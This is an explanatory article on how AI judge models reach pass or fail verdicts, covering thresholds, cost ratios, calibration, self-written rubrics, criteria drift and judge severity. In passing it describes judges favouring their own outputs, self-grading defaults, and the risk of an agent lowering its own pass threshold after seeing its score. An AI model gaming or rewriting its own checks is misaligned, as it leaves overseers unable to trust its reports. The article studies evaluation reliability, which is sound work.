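# Should an AI evaluator ever set its own pass criteria?

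## Criteria, score, threshold and verdict

An AI evaluator is a model that scores the work or behaviour of an AI system or a person. Most current evaluators are large language models, usually called judge models, that are given a piece of work and instructions for marking it. Companies use judge models to test chatbots before release, AI developers use them to grade and train other models, and researchers have tried them on student essays. They are popular because exact checks fail on open-ended text. A correct answer to "How do I reset my password?", for example, can be worded in thousands of ways.

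An AI evaluator that gives pass or fail verdicts needs a pass criterion, which has two parts. The criteria, or rubric, list what good work must do or avoid, and the threshold is the score at which work passes. People usually set the pass criterion, but in some designs the judge model sets part or all of it.

### From a reply to a verdict

Promptfoo makes a tool for testing language-model applications. Its guide *LLM as a Judge* gives the example of a customer who asks a company's support bot how to cancel a subscription. The criteria require the reply to mention the account settings, the cancellation button and the confirmation step, and forbid it to invent refund policies or phone numbers. One reply lists the steps in order, and the judge returns a pass, a score of 1 and a one-sentence reason. Another makes up a support line for the customer to call and a 30-day money-back guarantee, and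 the judge returns a fail with a score of 0.

The software determines the verdict from the judge's pass-or-fail flag and its score. According to Promptfoo's *Model-graded metrics*, if the developer sets no threshold, the flag alone decides, so a reply with a pass flag and a score of zero passes. If the judge leaves out the flag, any score above zero passes. If the developer sets a threshold, the score must reach it, and a fail flag still fails the reply. The same judge output can therefore pass or fail depending on the threshold setting, even when the criteria are the same.

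A rubric with several criteria also needs a rule for combining the scores. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists three options: a weighted total that must reach a threshold, a requirement that every check passes, or a mixture. Microsoft's *Rubric evaluators (preview)* gives the example of an agent that takes restaurant bookings. A judge marks the agent from 1 to 5 on six criteria, and the service takes a weighted average and rescales it so that full marks give 1. Recognising what the customer wants has a weight of 9, and enforcing the restaurant's rules has a weight of 5. The default threshold is 0.5. An agent that correctly books a table for four scores 0.94 and passes, while one that books a party of twelve where the maximum is eight scores 0.35 and fails.

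The second agent, though, did badly on nearly everything. With the same weights, an agent that earned the lowest mark for enforcing the rules and full marks on everything else would score 0.87 and pass easily. Whether it should pass depends on how much an impossible booking would harm the restaurant, and Microsoft chose its default threshold of 0.5 without knowing anything about the restaurant.

### Four choices, and four ways a model can make them

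A pass criterion involves four choices that are easy to confuse: what counts as good work, how serious each kind of error is, where the threshold lies, and who may change any of these and when. The two kinds of error are a false pass (bad work that passes) and a false fail (good work that fails).

A model can make any one of these choices while people make the rest. In Microsoft's service, a model can write the criteria and their weights from the agent's instructions, and people may then edit them and set the threshold. *Model Grading*, the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, describes a judge that applies a criterion that people supply and answers C for correct or I for incorrect, so the judge decides how nearly right an answer has to be. A developer could also ask a model only how much worse one error is than another, such as an invented refund compared with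 a needless rewrite, and combine its estimate with criteria that people wrote. The power to change a threshold can be separate from the power to set it. An agent with write access to a configuration file could lower the threshold after seeing its own score, even if it had no part in choosing the original.

A pass criterion, or part of one, is self-set when the scoring model also chose it. This takes four forms, some of which are much easier for outsiders to inspect than others.

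The most visible way for an AI evaluator to set its own pass criteria is to write them. Google Cloud recommends what it calls adaptive rubrics. A model reads each prompt and writes a list of pass-or-fail tests for it, and the service then grades the response against them. For a request to summarise an article on renewable energy in four optimistic sentences, the tests are that the response summarises the article, has exactly four sentences and stays optimistic. The sample response ends on a problem with the electricity grid, so it fails the test for optimism and gets a pass rate of 66.7%. The model chose the criteria, but Google's example sets no overall pass mark, so whoever reads the result still has to decide whether passing two of the three tests is enough.

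A model may instead name a number, such as the score a barely competent exam candidate should reach. Anyone can read and dispute that number, but the model's stated reasons may not be what produced the number.

A bare pass or fail is harder to deal with because the judge must be applying some standard that its output doesn't show. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, point out that a judge available only through a company's programming interface exposes no decision threshold. They instead ask for a graded score and set the threshold themselves, using one rule for every judge. A judge that uses only a few distinct scores leaves few possible thresholds, but the one chosen is at least visible.

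There is some reason to want an explicit threshold, because the standard behind a bare verdict can favor one kind of error. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark of judges for agents that operate computers, found three false passes for every false fail across the judges it tested, and about two for every one among the strongest, though nobody had decided that false passes were more tolerable. The judges relied on the agent's own account of its work far more than on the screenshots, so they tended to miss failed runs that ended with a claim of success. A judge's severity, its consistent tendency to score lower or higher than a reference, can also make a fixed pass mark harder or easier to reach.

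The remaining form is a threshold computed from data. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), the user specifies the highest rate of wrong verdicts they will accept. The method then uses examples with human labels to find how uncertain the judge may be before it has to withhold its verdict, with a statistical guarantee on the errors that remain. Calling this threshold "self-set" is a stretch, because although the judge's uncertainty goes into the calculation, people supply both the labels and the error limit.

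### How the costs fix the threshold

For a judge that reports a probability, the threshold follows from the costs in a few lines of algebra. Let p be the probability that a reply is good, C_FP the cost of a false pass and C_FF the cost of a false fail, and assume that correct verdicts cost nothing. Passing the reply is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Failing the reply is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_FF. Passing is at least as cheap when

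(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FF

which rearranges to

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FF).

Suppose a judge gives a reply p = 0.8. If letting an invented refund policy through is nine times as bad as sending a good reply back for a rewrite, the threshold is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9, and the reply fails. Passing it has an expected loss of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, compared with 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for failing it. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5 and the reply passes. The reply and the judge's estimate are the same in both cases, but the verdict changes because the threshold depends on how much worse one error is than the other, which the estimate doesn't include.

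Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the general version of this rule, which also covers the costs and benefits of correct decisions. Under this rule, it can be right to act against the more probable answer. For example, a bank may reasonably refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. In the simple version above, the threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both doesn't change it. But the ratio can vary from case to case. In Elkan's card example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of the payment, so no single threshold suits every payment. The same problem arises with a support bot that invents refunds for both ten-dollar subscriptions and ten-thousand-dollar contracts.

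People get these costs wrong too. Elkan examined a well-known set of loan data whose published cost table listed a cost of 0 for turning away a bad customer and 1 for turning away a good one. The bank's cash flow is the same in both cases because it has lent nothing. The table had mixed real losses with missed profits. Human control over the cost ratio therefore doesn't guarantee a sensible one, but it does leave the choice to people who can find out how an error affects the business or the customer.

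When it is hard to put a price on errors, people can set tolerable error rates instead. For language models in finance, Sarmah, Li and colleagues (2024) propose in *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* to first establish how much risk stakeholders will bear, then translate that into an acceptable percentage for each type of error, and only then calculate a threshold from labelled examples. They don't settle how to measure stakeholders' risk tolerance, which is arguably the difficult part.

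An obvious shortcut is to tell the judge how serious each error is and let it decide. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, using four AI code reviewers and 720 software patches, half of which had failed their tests. One version of the prompt described both errors as equally serious. The other described accepting a bad patch as ten times as serious as rejecting a good one, and gave the matching threshold. By the formula, the second prompt should raise the threshold for acceptance to about a 91% chance that the patch is good, without changing the reviewer's estimate of that chance.

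The estimates moved anyway, by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average, and three of the four reviewers tended to report a *lower* risk of failure when the penalty for failure was higher. Much of the movement was noise, since repeating an unchanged prompt also gives different numbers. After Kudum and colleagues subtracted this noise, 2 to 7 points remained, and for one reviewer the remainder was not clearly above zero. The reviewers' decisions were poor regardless, with losses of about 1.4 to 3.7 per pair of patches, compared with 1 for rejecting every patch. When the researchers took the estimates from the equal-penalty prompt and applied the ten-to-one rule in ordinary code, losses fell to between 1.0 and 1.13.

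That is still no better than rejecting everything, and the rule accepted at most 2.25% of the patches. The estimates were too weak to support such a high threshold. Even so, the experiment gives a decent reason to keep the cost ratio in code rather than in the judge's prompt, so that it cannot influence the estimate and people can check it.

All of this assumes that p is calibrated. Calibration is how well scores or stated confidence match a trusted outside standard, or the step that makes them match. If a judge is calibrated, about 80% of the replies it scores 0.8 are good. Brom (2026) stresses in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that this is a property of groups of predictions and implies nothing about any single answer. Calibration also may not carry over to new material. Brom calibrated a cut-off for one commercial model on English text to keep its accepted answers 95% accurate, but the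 cut-off met that target in only 8 of 51 other language settings.

A rubric score is usually not a probability. The booking agent's 0.94 is a weighted average of marks, not a 94% chance that the booking was right. To get a usable p, someone would have to have people check many conversations with scores near 0.94 and work out what fraction were good. Until then, a default threshold of 0.5 on a rubric score has the same number as the formula's equal-cost threshold but not the same meaning.

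### When the bar is fixed, and whose work it measures

Pre-specification means fixing the criteria and threshold in writing before anyone sees the results. It prevents people, or models, from changing them to fit the results. Chen and colleagues, for example, registered in advance that human annotators had to reach an agreement of 0.75 on how an edit changed a claim. For practical use, Promptfoo recommends adjusting the rubric on one set of labelled examples until the judge agrees with people more than 90% of the time, testing it on a second set not used for tuning, and then locking it.

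Sometimes criteria written in advance are wrong. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. A researcher at the company then found, among other faults, that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After the faults were fixed and the agent was given a less restrictive set-up, the score rose to 95%. Anthropic fairly presents this as a warning about bad graders, but it is also a case of a developer revising its own model's marks upwards after a disappointing result, which pre-specification is meant to guard against. The correction is credible because an outsider can check that the rejected answer was a rounded form of the expected one, and a vaguer complaint about the criteria would deserve less trust.

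Separation of duties divides a task so that no one party can both make an error and approve it. Chen and colleagues used one family of models to generate their test items, another to verify them and a third to judge them, and had human annotators decide the direction of each edit. Software defaults can work against this separation. In the UK AISI tool, the model under evaluation grades itself if the developer names no grader, unless the developer turns on a setting that raises an error instead. If nobody specifies a judge in Promptfoo, it uses the model set as the one to test for many of the grading jobs too.

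Grading one's own work differs from setting one's own criteria, since a model can grade its own answers against tests that people wrote, or invent the standard for someone else's work. The risk in self-grading is self-preference, a judge's tendency to overrate its own outputs or those of its model family. Clear criteria written by someone else evidently do not eliminate this bias. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested for it with criteria that were as objective as possible, such as "no commas" or a unit test for code. Among criteria that an output had failed, some judges were over 50% more likely to mark them as met when the output was their own. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points.

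Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, reported a milder result. Ten models chose story ingredients from a common pool, then scored one another's selections without knowing who had made them. Overall self-preference vanished once the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and each judge's severity, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same score. When the selections were labelled, judges favoured those marked as their own, which averaged about 4.9 out of 7, over those marked as another model's, which averaged about 4.5, regardless of who had actually made them.

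The two findings are compatible because the story selections contained no prose by the judge, whereas Pombal and colleagues had judges read their own text and code, which a model may recognise without a label. Hiding the author's name is easy and worth doing, but for written work a judge from another model family is safer. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a majority vote of judges from five families also reduced the bias but did not remove it.

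## Models that write their own rubrics

A judge with no self-preference will still give wrong verdicts if its rubric is poor. A model that writes a rubric is likely to leave out some requirements, because much of what makes an answer good never appears in the request. Someone who asks for a walking tour for elderly visitors may not mention rest breaks or accessible routes, but a tour without them would be useless. The example comes from *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether judge models can write such unstated requirements into a rubric.

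### The same judge with three rubrics

RubricBench consists of 1,147 pairs of responses, each labeled with the response people preferred. Zhang and colleagues selected the hard pairs from existing collections. In some, the request has several requirements. In others, the worse response is at least 1.5 times as long as the better one, or is more neatly formatted, or sounds more confident, or reaches a plausible conclusion by faulty reasoning.

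Nine expert annotators wrote the human rubrics. For each request, two of them worked independently and saw only the instruction, so they could not shape the criteria to suit a particular response. A senior reviewer then kept only the criteria on which the two agreed. Most of the rubrics have four to six yes-or-no items.

Each judge then picked the better response in every pair under three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the instruction, and with the human rubric. Everything else stayed the same. Guessing would score 50%.

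| Judge | Human rubric (%) | Self-written rubric (%) | Human minus self-written | No rubric (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.7 | 56.4 | 28.3 | 52.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.9 | 54.6 | 28.3 | 51.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 85.3 | 58.0 | 27.3 | 56.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 84.9 | 57.8 | 27.1 | 38.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.4 | 46.7 | 26.7 | 40.2 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 84.2 | 59.3 | 24.9 | 56.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 82.5 | 60.4 | 22.1 | 57.3 |

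Zhang and colleagues found that judges scored about 27 points higher with human rubrics than with rubrics they wrote themselves, and the gap was at least 22 points for every judge. Writing their own rubrics helped judges much less. Compared with using no rubric, DeepSeek-v3.2 gained 19 points, but the other six gained only about 2 to 7. Two judges did worse than guessing without a rubric, which is possible because the researchers chose pairs whose surface features point to the wrong answer.

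The low scores could reflect bad rubrics or judges that apply rubrics badly. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues gave 100 of the pairs to two human annotators. The annotators were right 92% of the time with human rubrics and 61% with rubrics written by a Gemini model. Gemini itself was right 83% and 54% of the time, respectively. Switching from human to Gemini rubrics lowered accuracy by about 30 points for both the annotators and Gemini, whereas replacing the annotators with Gemini lowered it by 7 to 9. The sample is small, but this is good evidence that bad rubrics are the main reason for the low scores.

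More computation didn't help. When GPT-4o-mini wrote 32 rubrics for each request instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini-3-Flash stayed near 57% however many it wrote. Rounds of self-revision changed the scores by at most about a point. By contrast, Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with just two items picked at random from each human rubric.

The gap was widest for safety. Gemini-3-Flash chose the better response in 25.3% of the safety pairs when it used its own criteria, written with one common method, and in 91.3% when it used human ones. There are only about 80 such pairs, but a score so far below chance suggests a consistent mistake. The models tended to write criteria for carrying out the request when the better response was a refusal. One request was for fetishistic content about a real celebrity, and the model's rubric checked for vivid physical detail.

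### What the models left out

One request in the benchmark reads, in full, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The user gives no interest rate. Over 30 years, a lump sum of 120,000 would grow to about 291,000 at 3% a year or about 519,000 at 5%. If the user meant a deposit of 120,000 every year, the total at 3% would be about 5.7 million.

The human rubric therefore checks whether the response points out the missing information, asks the user for it and avoids calculating from guessed figures. The model's rubric checks whether the arithmetic is right under whatever assumptions the response makes. One response asks for the rate, and the other assumes 3% and calculates a total. The first wins under the human rubric but loses under the model's because it contains no number. Checking the arithmetic would make sense if the question were complete, but the model's rubric doesn't test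 whether it is.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens by comparing the human rubrics with those from five automatic methods. Rubric recall, the share of human criteria that also appear in the model's rubric, ranged from 26% to 54%. Even the best method missed nearly half of what the experts thought essential, although it starts from broad criteria that people chose.

They also report a "hallucination rate", the share of the model's criteria that match no human criterion, which ranged from 54% to 76%. The name is too harsh, because a useful criterion counts as hallucinated if the annotators left it out, and they deliberately left out anything they considered inessential. Three of the five methods also wrote 13 to 15 criteria per request, so most of their criteria were bound to go unmatched unless several made the same point. The recall figure is more worrying, since a missing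 requirement is more likely to reverse a verdict than a few superfluous ones.

Even with human rubrics, most of the judges got at least 15% of the pairs wrong. In one case, the rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge marked one response as failing this requirement but still chose it for its better explanation. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) found a more basic version of this fault in Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model. They kept medical answers the same and reversed the meaning of the criterion, which should have reversed the verdict. The verdict changed in only 17% of cases for answers from one model and 32% for answers from another. People who supply good criteria still have to check how the judge applies them.

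Judges in RubricBench choose between two responses, so the benchmark tests criteria but not where a model would set a pass threshold. The pairs are also unusually hard, so the gap may be smaller on everyday material.

Later work suggests that models do score lower with their own rubrics than with human ones, though the benefit of self-written rubrics over none looks less certain. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on the same pairs with different prompts. GPT-5.4 scored 60.3% with its own rubrics and 61.1% with none, and five other judges averaged about 57% in both conditions. GPT-4o-mini scored 56.1% without a rubric, compared with 40.2% in the original test, so the exact figures evidently depend a good deal on the set-up. But GPT-OSS-120B still scored much lower with its own rubrics (59.0%) than with human ones (83.1%).

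The evidence for newer models is less direct. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026), Li, Jin and colleagues had an agent running the model Muse Spark 1.1 build whole benchmarks, including the tasks, reference solutions and grading criteria. Without human direction, it produced a benchmark so easy that an outside model, Claude Opus 5, scored 98.0 out of 100. When a person gave one sentence of direction, Claude Opus 5 scored 83.1 on a benchmark about replies to peer reviewers. When a person specified in detail what to measure and how, and chose the source material, the score fell to 65.9.

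These benchmarks had only ten tasks each, and the unaided agent made a single run on a subject it chose. A low score is also poor evidence of a benchmark's quality, since a broken grader produces low scores too. Li and colleagues used five quality checks to guard against this, but Muse Spark 1.1 both wrote the benchmark and ran the checks.

### Learning criteria from human preferences

Sun and colleagues think that self-written rubrics fail because they describe good answers in general. When two responses are hard to rank, both may be clear and reasonably complete, so judging them on clarity and completeness won't show which is better. Their method, Support Vector Rubrics, starts with pairs of responses that people have already ranked and asks a model to identify what separates the better response from the worse one.

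The response pairs come from HelpSteer3, a public collection of human preferences. After the researchers removed items that overlapped with their test sets, 36,591 pairs remained. They give GPT-OSS-120B both responses in a pair, along with which one people preferred, and it proposes two to six criteria that the preferred response meets better. Software then merges near-duplicate criteria and stores the resulting set in a shared bank.

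The same model then compares two responses, A and B, on individual criteria. A criterion gives a mark of +1 if only A passes, −1 if only B passes and 0 if the result is the same for both. The method then adds 0.25 if the model thinks A is better on that criterion, or subtracts 0.25 if it prefers B. The overall comparison is a weighted sum of the marks:

F = Σ αᵢ × wᵢ × zᵢ

Here zᵢ is the mark on criterion i, wᵢ is the criterion's general importance, and αᵢ is its relevance to the request. If F is positive, A wins. Suppose three criteria have combined weights (α times w) of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and marks of 1.25, −1.25 and −0.25. Then F = 0.75 − 0.375 − 0.025 = 0.35, and A wins although B did better on two of the three criteria.

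Training adjusts the weights so that F favours the responses people preferred, by a comfortable margin if possible. Where F is wrong or only narrowly right, the model writes a plausible but worse response and proposes criteria that would distinguish it from the preferred one. The software then deletes criteria that have little weight and are rarely useful. The name comes from the support vector machine, a method for separating two classes in which the cases closest to the boundary determine its position.

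After three rounds, the researchers froze the weights and the bank, which by then held 1,024 criteria. For each new request, the system selects six criteria based on its wording, before the judge sees any response.

On RubricBench, this method raised GPT-OSS-120B from 59.0% to 82.8%, 0.3 points below its score with human rubrics. With the same frozen bank, four other judges scored between 77.4% and 82.4%.

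Much of the bank's accuracy came from human labels. When Sun and colleagues kept the selected criteria but weighted them equally, accuracy fell to 64.3%, the largest drop of any change they tried. The drop was only half as large when they asked the model to describe a good response instead of asking what separated the two responses. A model wrote every criterion in the bank, but human preferences determined which ones were kept and how much each counted. The bank is therefore only partly self-set, and its success is weak support for letting a judge write criteria without outside labels.

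The near-perfect result also calls for some caution because RubricBench took some of its pairs from HelpSteer3. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping text, but the bank may still reflect the preferences of annotators whose choices also supplied some of the test's labels. On three more general benchmarks, the same judge averaged 87.2% accuracy with the bank and 87.0% with no rubric. Self-written rubrics lowered its average to 78.5%.

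The learned criteria also lowered accuracy on the safety sections of two of those benchmarks, from 91.4% to 82.8% on one and from 83.3% to 72.4% on the other. Only 33 of the 1,024 criteria concern safety. Sun and colleagues link this to a shortage of refusals in HelpSteer3, and a model can learn from labels only about the kinds of mistakes that appear in them.

The learned and human rubrics had similar accuracy, but they disagreed on 26.8% of the RubricBench pairs, and each was right in about half of those cases. When a user asked for a polished version of a self-introduction, the learned criteria favoured a tidy list of suggestions over the rewritten text, because none of them checked whether the response had done what the user asked. The human rubric got this pair right. But for a request to write a polite email, the human rubric favoured a long reply full of topics the user hadn't mentioned.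 Experts' criteria are a better starting point than a model's, but they also contain mistakes, some of which people notice only when they look at actual responses.

### Criteria that change during grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched developers discover such mistakes. They built a tool called EvalGen, in which GPT-4 suggests criteria and the user edits them. GPT-4 then writes several possible checks for each criterion, either as code or as instructions for a judge model. Meanwhile, the user marks sample outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those marks.

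Nine people who built language-model products for a living each tried the tool for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. They had to devise checks for a program that read 100 tweets, picked out up to three well-known people or things from each tweet and described them in a sentence. The program was instructed not to extract hashtags.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. One participant noticed that some outputs listed "Nike" where the tweet had only "#Nike", and was no longer sure whether the rule on hashtags forbade this. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said. Two others began by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to pass outputs in which most of the items were proper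 nouns.

Shankar and colleagues use the term "criteria drift" because people need criteria to grade outputs but discover their criteria by grading. They conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before judging any outputs. That is a strong claim to base on nine people, most of whom were using a prompt that somebody else had written. The RubricBench annotators wrote useful criteria without seeing any responses. However, they wrote a separate rubric for each request, while the developers needed one set of criteria to cover 100 different outputs.

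The two examples of drift also deserve different treatment. The question about "#Nike" exposed a real ambiguity in the instructions, which the developer had to settle. The change from "all" to "most" made the test easier after the program had done badly on it. The original rule may have been too strict, but a developer who keeps making such changes will end up with a test that the program is sure to pass.

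*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and models change their criteria. Five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, ten lay users and five language models wrote criteria for requests about nutrition or algebra, then revised them after reading three responses to each request. The experts put much of their specialist knowledge into their first criteria, such as a limit on the added sugar in a breakfast cereal. After reading the responses, they often added criteria to correct errors. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling because a response had recommended them.

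The models mostly turned what they saw in the responses into new requirements. One decided that a good answer should explain how refined grains relate to the glycaemic index, a term that a dietitian wanted left out. A model that revises its criteria like this could make the tested system's errors part of the standard. The models dated from 2024 or earlier and had only simple instructions, so newer ones may do better. All the groups' criteria, including those written by people, became more alike after they read the same responses, and Szymanski and colleagues ask whether some criteria drift is overfitting to a few examples.

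Human editing of a model's criteria can still help. In a separate test on product descriptions, Shankar and colleagues chose the criteria themselves, and EvalGen produced four checks that caught 73% of the bad outputs, while a fully automatic predecessor produced nine that caught 49%. Both sets wrongly failed 39% of the good outputs. But on medical transcripts the two systems were equally accurate, and the human choices only shortened the list of checks.

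### Revise first, then freeze

Developers can allow for criteria drift and still pre-specify their criteria if they follow Promptfoo's advice to keep separate examples for tuning and testing, and freeze the criteria before the test. Sun and colleagues froze their bank of criteria before testing, and medical researchers fix a trial's stopping rules before the results come in for much the same reason.

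A developer with 300 tweets, for instance, could grade 100 of them, decide how to treat "#Nike" and proper nouns, write down the criteria, and apply them unchanged to the other 200. The developer may still choose the more lenient rule, but without knowing how it will affect the final score. If a new kind of failure turns up among the 200, the developer keeps the score from the original criteria and adds the new criterion to the next version, which needs fresh tweets for its own test.

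This takes more data and more human grading, and it doesn't settle the criteria permanently. Shankar and colleagues point out that any change to the model or its instructions can bring new kinds of failure and make the criteria drift again. It therefore makes sense to number and date each version of the criteria, and to grade old and new systems with the same version before comparing them. The criteria can still stay fixed while a test is running.

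In the first stage, a judge model can usefully suggest any number of criteria while people check them against labelled examples and discard the bad ones. Some coding agents similarly negotiate test criteria before work begins. Once the criteria are frozen, the model's suggestions have to wait for the next version, unless they reveal an error in the existing criteria.

### Challenging a criterion and setting one

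In October 2026, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues encountered that exception in *TheoPhysEval*. They asked physicists for unpublished research problems with answers that are easy to check and hard to guess. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. The researchers gave each of the 50 problems specific values so that most answers came out as numbers, which avoided the need for a judge model and its possible errors. With web search and code execution, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra got 49 of the 50 right.

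Some of those 49 answers had first counted as wrong. When the physicists looked into the disagreements, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. After they corrected the answer key, GPT-6-Astra's answers counted as right. Two other problems didn't specify which convention to use, so the researchers changed the key to accept the conventions the AI systems had chosen.

A rigid freeze on the answer key would have kept correct answers marked as wrong. But GPT-6-Astra could not change the key itself. Its answers gave the physicists a reason to check their work, and the physicists decided what to change. If a model has the right to challenge a criterion, somebody else has to consider its objection, but if it has the right to set the criterion, its view takes effect whether or not anyone else agrees.

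A larger audit shows why the difference matters. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed questions from six benchmarks that models appeared to have failed. Some faults were trivial. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity. In the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, the physicists reviewed 98 questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol. They blamed the question or its reference solution in 86 cases, the grader in 4 and the model in 8.

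So the model's disagreement with the key was a strong sign that something needed checking. But the model was wrong 8 times out of 98, and those wrong answers would also have passed if disagreement alone had been enough to change the key.

Challenges can also distort a score even when people decide every one correctly. On Humanity's Last Exam, Ansari and colleagues checked only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, then dropped the 86 faulty ones, leaving 116 of the original 202. The model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but removing so many failed questions would raise any model's score. The questions it passed may also have had faults. CMT-Benchmark, a set of problems about the physics of solids and similar materials, gives a fairer comparison because experts repaired 29 of its 50 questions and dropped only one. GPT-5.6-Sol's score still rose, from 61.0% to 87.2%.

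Reviewing a random sample of passes along with the disputed failures would reduce this bias. It might also catch errors that the model shares with the answer key. Some physicists who contributed to TheoPhysEval had used AI tools to solve their own problems. If a tool and the tested model made the same mistake, the model's answer would match the key, and a review of only the disputed failures would miss it.

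Physicists can settle a challenge by redoing the calculation, but many criteria can't be checked that way. A model could object to the human rubric for the savings question, arguing that most users would rather have a rough estimate than a request for more information. The objection might be right and would deserve consideration. But the answer depends on what users want and how much harm a misleading figure could do, so the people responsible for the service would have to find that out and decide.

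## How strict AI essay graders are at a fixed pass mark

People can write the criteria and choose the pass mark without controlling how good the work has to be, because that also depends on how severely the AI judge scores. If the pass mark is 600 out of 1,000, a decent essay passes with a judge that gives it 750 and fails with one that gives it 550. Nothing in a judge's output shows how severe the judge is.

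The best evidence on the size of this effect comes from *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), which tested judge models with methods that exam researchers developed for human markers.

### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

The essays come from two public collections. One supplied 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, the exam Brazilian students take at the end of secondary school. Markers score each of five skills from 0 to 200, for a total out of 1,000. The other supplied 1,400 English essays in four sets with different tasks and scales, and two trained raters scored each essay independently.

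Sunkavalli had twelve models from the Claude, Nova, Llama and Qwen families each score every essay three times. Claude Sonnet 4 did not score the English essays because its provider cut off access partway through the study. Ten of the twelve were cheap or mid-priced, and stronger models have since appeared, so the exact figures are weak evidence about the best current judges.

Sunkavalli measured severity as the average gap between a judge's scores and the human scores for the same essays. On the Portuguese essays, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human markers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them. The other ten judges averaged between 23 and 148 points below the human markers.

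The most lenient and most severe judges were thus 219 points apart on average. According to the official guide for candidates, *Redação do Enem 2023* (2023), two people mark each exam essay, and a third marks it if their totals differ by more than 100 points. The gap between the two models is more than twice that limit.

The human scores for the Portuguese essays are a weak reference. They come from websites that correct practice essays, and the collection doesn't record who the markers were or how many marked each essay. If those markers were generous, the judges look more severe than they are. This doesn't affect the 219-point gap, which compares two judges on the same essays.

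The English essays have better human scores to compare against, and there too, all eleven judges gave lower scores on average than the trained raters on all four sets. The two raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the gap between the highest and lowest judge averages was 15% to 33% of the scale, depending on the set. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) also reports that models tended to score essays lower than human raters did, mainly by a consistent amount.

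A judge's severity on one task doesn't reliably predict its severity on another. Llama 3.3, the only lenient judge on the Portuguese essays, scored the English ones 19% of the scale below the human raters. Qwen3-32B scored 1% below them on one English set and 32% below on another. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese rubric, the judges stayed in nearly the same order from lenient to severe, but rewording the English one changed the order considerably.

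Sunkavalli worked alone but wrote down the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data, and released all the scores. The record of when the plan was frozen is in the author's own files, so outsiders cannot verify the date.

### Why correlation misses a moved bar

Developers often choose a judge by how well its scores correlate with human scores. The twelve judges had similar correlations on the Portuguese essays, between 0.47 and 0.56. Sonnet 4.6, the strictest, had a slightly higher correlation than Llama 3.3, the most lenient.

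An invented example with five essays shows how this can happen. Judge B gives every essay exactly 150 points less than Judge A.

| Essay | Human score | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 520 | 370 |
| 2 | 580 | 560 | 410 |
| 3 | 640 | 660 | 510 |
| 4 | 700 | 680 | 530 |
| 5 | 780 | 780 | 630 |

Both judges' scores have a correlation of 0.98 with the human scores. But at a pass mark of 600, the human marker and Judge A pass three essays, while Judge B passes one.

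The reason is in the formula. If x is the human score, y is the judge's score, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages, the correlation is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

The correlation, r, uses only the distance of each of the judge's scores from the judge's own average. Subtracting 150 points from every score also lowers the average by 150, so the distances and r stay the same. Correlation measures whether the judge spaces the essays out as the human marker does, but whether an essay reaches a fixed pass mark depends on its actual score.

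Other statistics do change when scores shift. Cohen's kappa measures how often two markers give the same score, after allowing for chance matches. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical case of a judge that scores answers 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its scores have a correlation of 0.95 with human scores but a kappa of only 0.45. In the paper's actual test of 54 judges, 36 had correlations of at least 0.80, and 9 of those 36 still fell short on kappa.

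Kappa doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient or too severe. Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Maverick both had a weighted kappa of 0.38 on the Portuguese essays, yet one was 30 points too lenient and the other 40 points too severe. To show a judge's severity, evaluations need to report its average score minus the average reference score.

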